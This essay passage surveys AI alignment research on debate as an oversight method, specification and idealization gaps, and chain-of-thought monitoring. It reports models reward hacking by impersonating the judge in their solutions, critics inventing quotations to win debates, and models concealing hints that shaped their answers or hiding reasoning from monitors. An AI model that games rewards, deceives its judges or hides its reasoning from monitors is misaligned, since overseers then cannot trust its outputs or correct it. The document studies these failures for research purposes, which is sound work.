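In August 2026 Google DeepMind reported an experiment much closer to what Michael had asked for. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) let the model choose its own answer. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved a competition mathematics problem, and the same model, acting as critic, attacked the solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the final answer was right. It voted eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

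The team compared this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces RLHF's human raters with an AI judge. In this comparison, the judge read the solution without a critique. The team also trained a third model on the true answers to estimate the best achievable result. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on the true answers. The solver surpassed the judge, which could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself.

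The 45% is uncertain because it comes from four debate runs and three RLAIF runs, but only one run with the true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the share would have been 37% or 57%. The team also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent in its statistics, which overstates confidence that debate was better.

The results after the peak matter more, because on a task without known answers developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall. They need a method that does not depend on stopping training at the right moment. Without a critic, the solver turned to *reward hacking*, raising its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of solving problems better. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500,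 and accuracy fell while rewards kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak.

The team also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, without a critic. This led to reward hacking even faster than ordinary RLAIF did, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Side-by-side comparison had helped in the QuALITY experiment, where one of the two answers was always right. Two attempts at a mathematics problem can both be wrong, as Michael had warned, which may explain the different result.

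Debate therefore made a model's own answers more accurate without the human judges that Michael expected it to need. But the gain was about two points, on problems with a single checkable answer. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefit carries over to tasks without such an answer, such as open-ended research. In those tasks, the judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is only plausible.

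### A critic that also cheats

Debate held off reward hacking only when the team limited the critic to 50 to 150 words. Without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour length. Accuracy then collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title as the paper. Even within the limits, the critic used capital letters and declared that solutions had catastrophic flaws. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode them.

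Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who must make the strongest case regardless of guilt. Their argument holds as long as correct solutions still fare better than wrong ones under the critic's attacks. If the critic wins every time, the solver's reward no longer depends on whether the answer is right. A word limit prevents that, but it may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

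Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate while the judging got worse, as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. In the 2024 self-play experiment, the judge improved while the debaters practised defending wrong answers as well as right ones. Training can therefore make the judge more accurate without making the model more accurate, or the reverse.

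Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with access to the true answers. The critics learned well when they only had to say whether a solution was right, but improved slowly when they had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge was either too inconsistent for the critics to learn from or too hard to persuade. In either case, access to the true answers helped the critics less than the theory of debate assumes.

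### Does the critic need training?

If an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could avoid much of this trouble. Dewi Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) tested the idea with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 28 problems in coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs. They generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated stronger training by selecting the solutions and critiques that did best with a weaker judge. On coding and proofs, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic without selecting its critiques reduced this problem, and selecting the best critiques didn't measurably help further.

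The group calls the result on critics inconclusive because its estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit. The result also conflicts with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic. One possible reason is that selection chooses among answers the model can already give, whereas long training lets a solver learn to get past a critic that never changes. If so, a fixed critic would look adequate in a short test but fail as training continues.

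In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Ethan Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on coding problems and visual puzzles, without training any of them. The critic could agree with the solution. In three pairs, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

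In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critique rather than check it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could check for these differences before training. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, and this matters because the model is rewarded for a bad answer each time the judge accepts one.

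The evidence on replies is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that speeches after the first critique added nothing. At Arcadia Alignment, letting the solver reply improved accuracy on coding and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues saw no gain from a reply with their usual judge. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, a reply restored most of the lost accuracy. That fits the original theory that a judge needs the exchange most when it cannot work out the answer itself. But in those debates the critic often invented quotations, and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations.

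### How much do the judge's mistakes matter?

Most theory of debate assumes that the debaters already know what will convince the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study how debaters could learn this from a series of verdicts, and prove that a few wrong verdicts can do disproportionate harm.

In ordinary learning, where someone reveals the correct answer after each attempt, *k* false corrections eventually add little more than *k* mistakes. A learner whose teacher is wrong 1% of the time therefore ends up wrong about 1% of the time. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems on which a learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge errs *k* times. When *d* is large, a judge who is wrong in 1% of debates can leave the learner wrong in far more than 1%.

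They also construct a case in which two opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while two that cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Opposed debaters try to win each exchange, which may reveal little about how the judge decides, whereas cooperating debaters can choose arguments in order to learn from the verdict. These are worst cases, and real tasks may be easier. But they give reason to doubt that a judge's occasional errors will average out over a long training run, even when no debater is trying to exploit them.

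## Would a truthful AI also be an aligned one?

Michael rejects the argument that debate would solve alignment if it made AI systems reliably truthful, calling it a motte and bailey. In his October 2024 talk, he reported that some people call truthfulness "alignment-complete", meaning that whoever solves truthfulness has solved all of alignment. They argue that people could ask a truthful system what it ought to do and it would tell them.

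The term comes from a type of medieval castle. The bailey is the courtyard where people want to live, and the motte is the fortified mound they retreat to when attacked. In an argument, the bailey is an ambitious claim and the motte is a modest one that is easy to defend. The fallacy is to defend the modest claim when challenged and then carry on as if that had proved the ambitious one.

The modest claim is that good oversight will lead an AI to any conclusion that a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. The ambitious claim is that the AI will therefore truthfully answer questions about values, such as "what is the right thing for me to do?" Michael objects that nobody knows how to give training feedback on those answers. A debater arguing about a short story can quote the passage that settles the dispute, but has no such text to quote about what a particular person should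 want.

A defender could reply that what someone would want after careful thought is a question of fact, so a truthful AI would by definition answer it correctly. But developers have to train an AI to be truthful, and they can only do that on questions whose answers somebody can judge. The argument assumes that the AI would stay truthful on the rest.

### Two gaps between a request and a wish

Michael's reply involves three parties: the *principal* (the person the AI acts for), the AI, and an overseer who checks the AI's work. Suppose Maria asks an AI assistant for the cheapest two-bedroom flat within half an hour of her office. The assistant finds one, and the overseer checks it, using a debate if necessary. The overseer confirms that the flat has two bedrooms, is 28 minutes from the office and costs less than any other that qualifies. The flat is above a nightclub, but the assistant still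 earns the full reward because the flat meets every condition Maria stated.

The assistant told no lies, but Maria wanted a quiet flat and didn't say so. Michael calls the difference between what a principal wants and what they say the *specification gap*. The overseer has only Maria's words, and so can reward the assistant for following her instruction but not for doing what she meant. Michael adds that RLHF often works like this. A good assistant would probably mention the nightclub anyway, because most people would care about it, but the gap is harder to bridge when a wish is unusual.

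One remedy is to let principals give the feedback themselves, so that Maria could mark the flat down. But the debaters would then need to know her values to choose relevant arguments. One universal debater could not serve both Maria, for whom noise is decisive, and a neighbour who goes dancing every night and doesn't care about it. In training, a model would also have to stand in for the principals, as it does for human judges. Michael thinks this is reasonable for an overseer who judges facts, because people can agree on common standards of evidence. But a model of principals would have to represent many people with different needs, and it may fail on those unlike the people it learned from. If it learned from young office workers, it could misjudge what a wheelchair user needs from a flat.

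Michael thinks the biggest problem is that people are often wrong about what they want. Maria may move into a quiet flat near the office and realise after a few months that she is lonely and would rather live near her sister. The *idealization gap* is Michael's term for the difference between what principals think they want and what they would want on good reflection. Maria's feedback cannot close this gap, because she is mistaken about what she wants when she rates the flats, and the wiser Maria who would be the ideal judge does not exist.

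The idealization gap is a stronger objection to the claim that truthfulness is enough, because nobody can recognise the right answer. An assistant can narrow the specification gap by asking questions, and Maria will recognise a flat that meets her unspoken wishes when she sees it.

Michael's group had encountered a simpler version of the problem in its 2023 experiment with human debaters, where some questions were ambiguous. They noted that the right reading of such a question for a real user depends on the user's situation, values and reasons for asking. Debaters might get this information from a user profile, infer it from the judge's remarks, or question the judge before committing to an answer.

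They also warned that a debater could persuade the judge to frame the question in a way that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. If a debater convinces Maria that only the rent matters, she may judge the rest of the debate correctly and still end up living above the nightclub.

### Specification sandwiching

At the end of the talk, Michael proposed an experiment he calls *specification sandwiching*. Ordinary sandwiching tests whether an oversight method helps non-experts perform as well as experts, while this version tests whether a process of reflection brings people closer to what they would want if they reflected well.

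It starts with a naive principal, who can judge immediate preferences but writes a specification that may not capture even those. A second AI then helps the principal work out what they want and how to say it. The principal revises the specification, and researchers use scalable oversight to align an AI with the new version. In Maria's case, the second AI might ask her to describe the homes where she was happiest. She might then notice that they were all near her sister and rewrite her request.

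In ordinary sandwiching, researchers use the experts' answers to check whether the method worked. A listener asked Michael where the correct answers would come from here, and how anyone would know that the new specification was better. He replied that the principal should judge it better at the end of the process. Maria should be able to look back and see how mistaken she had been. He conceded that an AI could manipulate someone into saying this. But anyone who thinks the problem is solvable must believe that people can say it and be right, so the task is to identify the conditions under which they would be wrong and design the process to avoid them.

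He is right that some changes of mind are improvements, and a method that treated them all as suspect would leave Maria stuck with her first request. But researchers can't find the conditions in which people are wrong by relying only on those people's approval. Researchers could ask Maria again a year later, or tell her how the AI had steered the conversation and see whether she still agreed. These checks would catch crude manipulation, but they couldn't show that her new wish was better, because a person can be sincerely happy with a worse choice for a long time.

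Michael answers the worry that debate rewards manipulation by relying on the opposing debater and the judge's rules to stop it. This answer is weaker when the dispute is about what Maria should want than when it is about facts. In a factual dispute, an opponent can expose a misleading quotation by supplying the rest of the passage. But when debaters argue about what Maria should want, both are trying to change her mind, and accusing the other of manipulation may be another way to do it. The judge's rules would also have to define manipulation, which Michael lists among the open questions.

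He does not seem to have published a test of the idea. The bibliography *Julian Michael* runs to October 2025, a few months after his move to Meta, and none of its titles mentions specification sandwiching.

Some philosophers would expect the experiment to fail. Spizzirri (2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no method that optimises towards a formal statement of values, such as a reward function, written principles or a learned model of people's preferences, can by itself produce robust alignment as AI systems become more capable and autonomous. One of Spizzirri's reasons is David Hume's point that facts about how people behave do not entail how they ought to behave. That is less of an obstacle for Maria's assistant, which needs only a good guess that she can correct. Spizzirri also draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that human values are many and have no common measure, which is more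 troubling for Michael's proposal. If Maria cannot weigh a short commute and a sister nearby on one scale, two equally fair processes of reflection might leave her with different wishes, and there would be no single ideal for her to approach.

### A more hopeful case for debate

Truthfulness might still be enough for some important uses of AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, explored this possibility in 2025 by sketching a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular use. Its alignment team argues that debate could supply correct training rewards even for superhuman systems if three further conditions hold:

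- The debaters do not avoid trying winning strategies in order to keep training from reinforcing them.
- The rules defeat obfuscated arguments, for which the team had the prover-estimator protocol in mind.
- The human input is good, meaning that human judges, or a model that simulates them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they face.

The trained system would still make some mistakes, so the team chose a setting in which a few mistakes do little harm. An AI agent does AI research in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, sends out a paper, and has its memory and surroundings reset. Developers put the paper through several debates and use it only if it passes them all. Training continues throughout. The team does not think current techniques could support a strong argument of this kind, and expects getting good human input to be among the hardest parts.

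Whether "good human input" covers Michael's gaps depends on what the judges have to decide. If they must decide what Maria would want on reflection, her misunderstanding of her own wishes would cause systematic errors. Good human input excludes such errors by definition, so the condition requires closing the idealization gap but provides no way to do it. The specification gap falls mostly outside the condition, because judges can reliably reward correct answers to the wrong question.

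UK AISI avoids much of this difficulty by limiting the system to research questions that involve no value judgements. One example is how best to store context for a computer-using agent. The limit may be hard to keep, because a second copy of the system would help developers prioritise research directions, and priorities depend partly on what the developers value. The team also treats the extent to which honest answers lead to aligned actions as an open problem. Its position is therefore compatible with Michael's, since the team defends a version of the modest claim in a setting where developers don't need the ambitious one.

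In the comments on the sketch, the writer Wei Dai worried that debates would raise questions unlike any the judges had considered before. People handle such questions by philosophical reasoning, which is slow and easily goes wrong. Geoffrey Irving replied that a debate could at least show that a question falls outside the range where people's theories are known to work. Physicists, for example, began to see the limits of Newton's theory long before they had a replacement. The system would then decline to answer. Irving accepts that this makes the system less useful, which is tolerable only if nobody needs the missing answers to keep up with a competitor.

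The judges may get even ordinary research questions wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents are likely to produce alignment research that looks compelling but contains systematic errors, even when they are not trying to sabotage it, and that people will find these errors harder to spot than those in human work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

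### Truthfulness about a model's own reasoning

An AI that cannot say what its principal ought to want might still be truthful about why it acted as it did. If Maria's assistant chose a flat because the letting agent had planted a recommendation in the advert, she would want to know. Language models often write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, but this may not be an accurate account of how they reached the answer.

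In 2023 Miles Turpin, Michael, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman found that a model's stated reasoning can be misleading. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, when they added text suggesting a particular answer to questions, the models shifted towards that answer but did not mention the suggestion in their reasoning. Later researchers found cases in which models trained to reason at length denied seeing a hint that they had demonstrably used. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can also make models rely on hints more without a matching increase in how often they disclose them.

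*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes the opposing view that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can be accurate and still leave something out, but a supervisor looking for cheating needs to know about the hint.

In June 2025 Michael co-authored *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi et al., 2025), which describes an attempt to train a model to admit such influences. The team gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured it. They looked for cases in which the cue changed the model's answer but the reasoning did not mention it. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the reasoning Llama had given for the same question without the cue, so that it said the cue had decided the answer. The team trained Llama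 on these edited texts, using two of seven kinds of cue.

Next came reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. Nine tenths of the questions contained a cue, and on those the model earned a reward only for the wrong answer that the cue indicated. The team compared the result with a model that had no preparation and one trained beforehand to ignore cues. Its main measure was the share of all responses that were undetected hacks:

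undetected hacks = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that admit it)

The figures below are averages for the five kinds of cue that the team left out of the preparation.

| Preparation | Admitted the cue, before → after reinforcement learning | Undetected hacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Trained to ignore cues | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Trained to admit cues | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

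Training the model to ignore cues looked best until the reward favoured following them. After that, all three models followed the cue at least 99% of the time, and only the one trained to admit following it usually admitted it. That model cheated as much as the others but was open about it, which Turpin and colleagues call "transparent misalignment". This is a small, concrete example of Michael's point that an AI can be truthful about what it is doing and still do the wrong thing.

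The 94% figure overstates how reliable the admissions were, because by the end the model was admitting influence almost every time. Its score for distinguishing real influence from none, where chance is 50%, rose from 68% to 77% during reinforcement learning and then fell to 57%. Admitting influence every time is accurate when the model always cheats, but it could cause many false alarms in ordinary use. The cues were also simple and similar to one another. Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, teaching a model to discuss reward hacks might lead it to find ones it would otherwise have missed.

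A month later Michael was one of some forty authors who made a broader case for monitoring models' reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose that an automated monitor read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. They accept that the text is incomplete, but argue that models cannot do hard tasks without it. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce. Longer reasoning has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, models tend to think out loud but don't have to, so a clean chain of thought is weak evidence of safety. Even so, models that cheat have often written phrases such as "Let's hack". Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, adds that models struggle to suppress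 information even when told to.

Developers could easily lose this advantage. Heavy training on final answers alone may let the reasoning drift from readable English, and new designs may let models reason in numbers instead of words. Rewarding reasoning that looks good may teach models to hide reasoning that looks bad. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how well they can monitor each model and to weigh the result when deciding whether to train or release it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes similar recommendations.

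Training a model to admit the influence of cues also shapes its reasoning, so Michael's two 2025 papers are in tension. Korbak and colleagues accept that some training of this kind may be worth a small loss of monitorability. Turpin and colleagues also did their training before reinforcement learning and never rewarded or punished the admissions afterwards, which may be why the model kept making them.

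A monitor also needs a standard for what counts as misbehaviour. It can flag a plan to cheat, but it has nothing to flag if Maria's assistant reasons openly that the flat above the nightclub is the cheapest and therefore the best match for her request.
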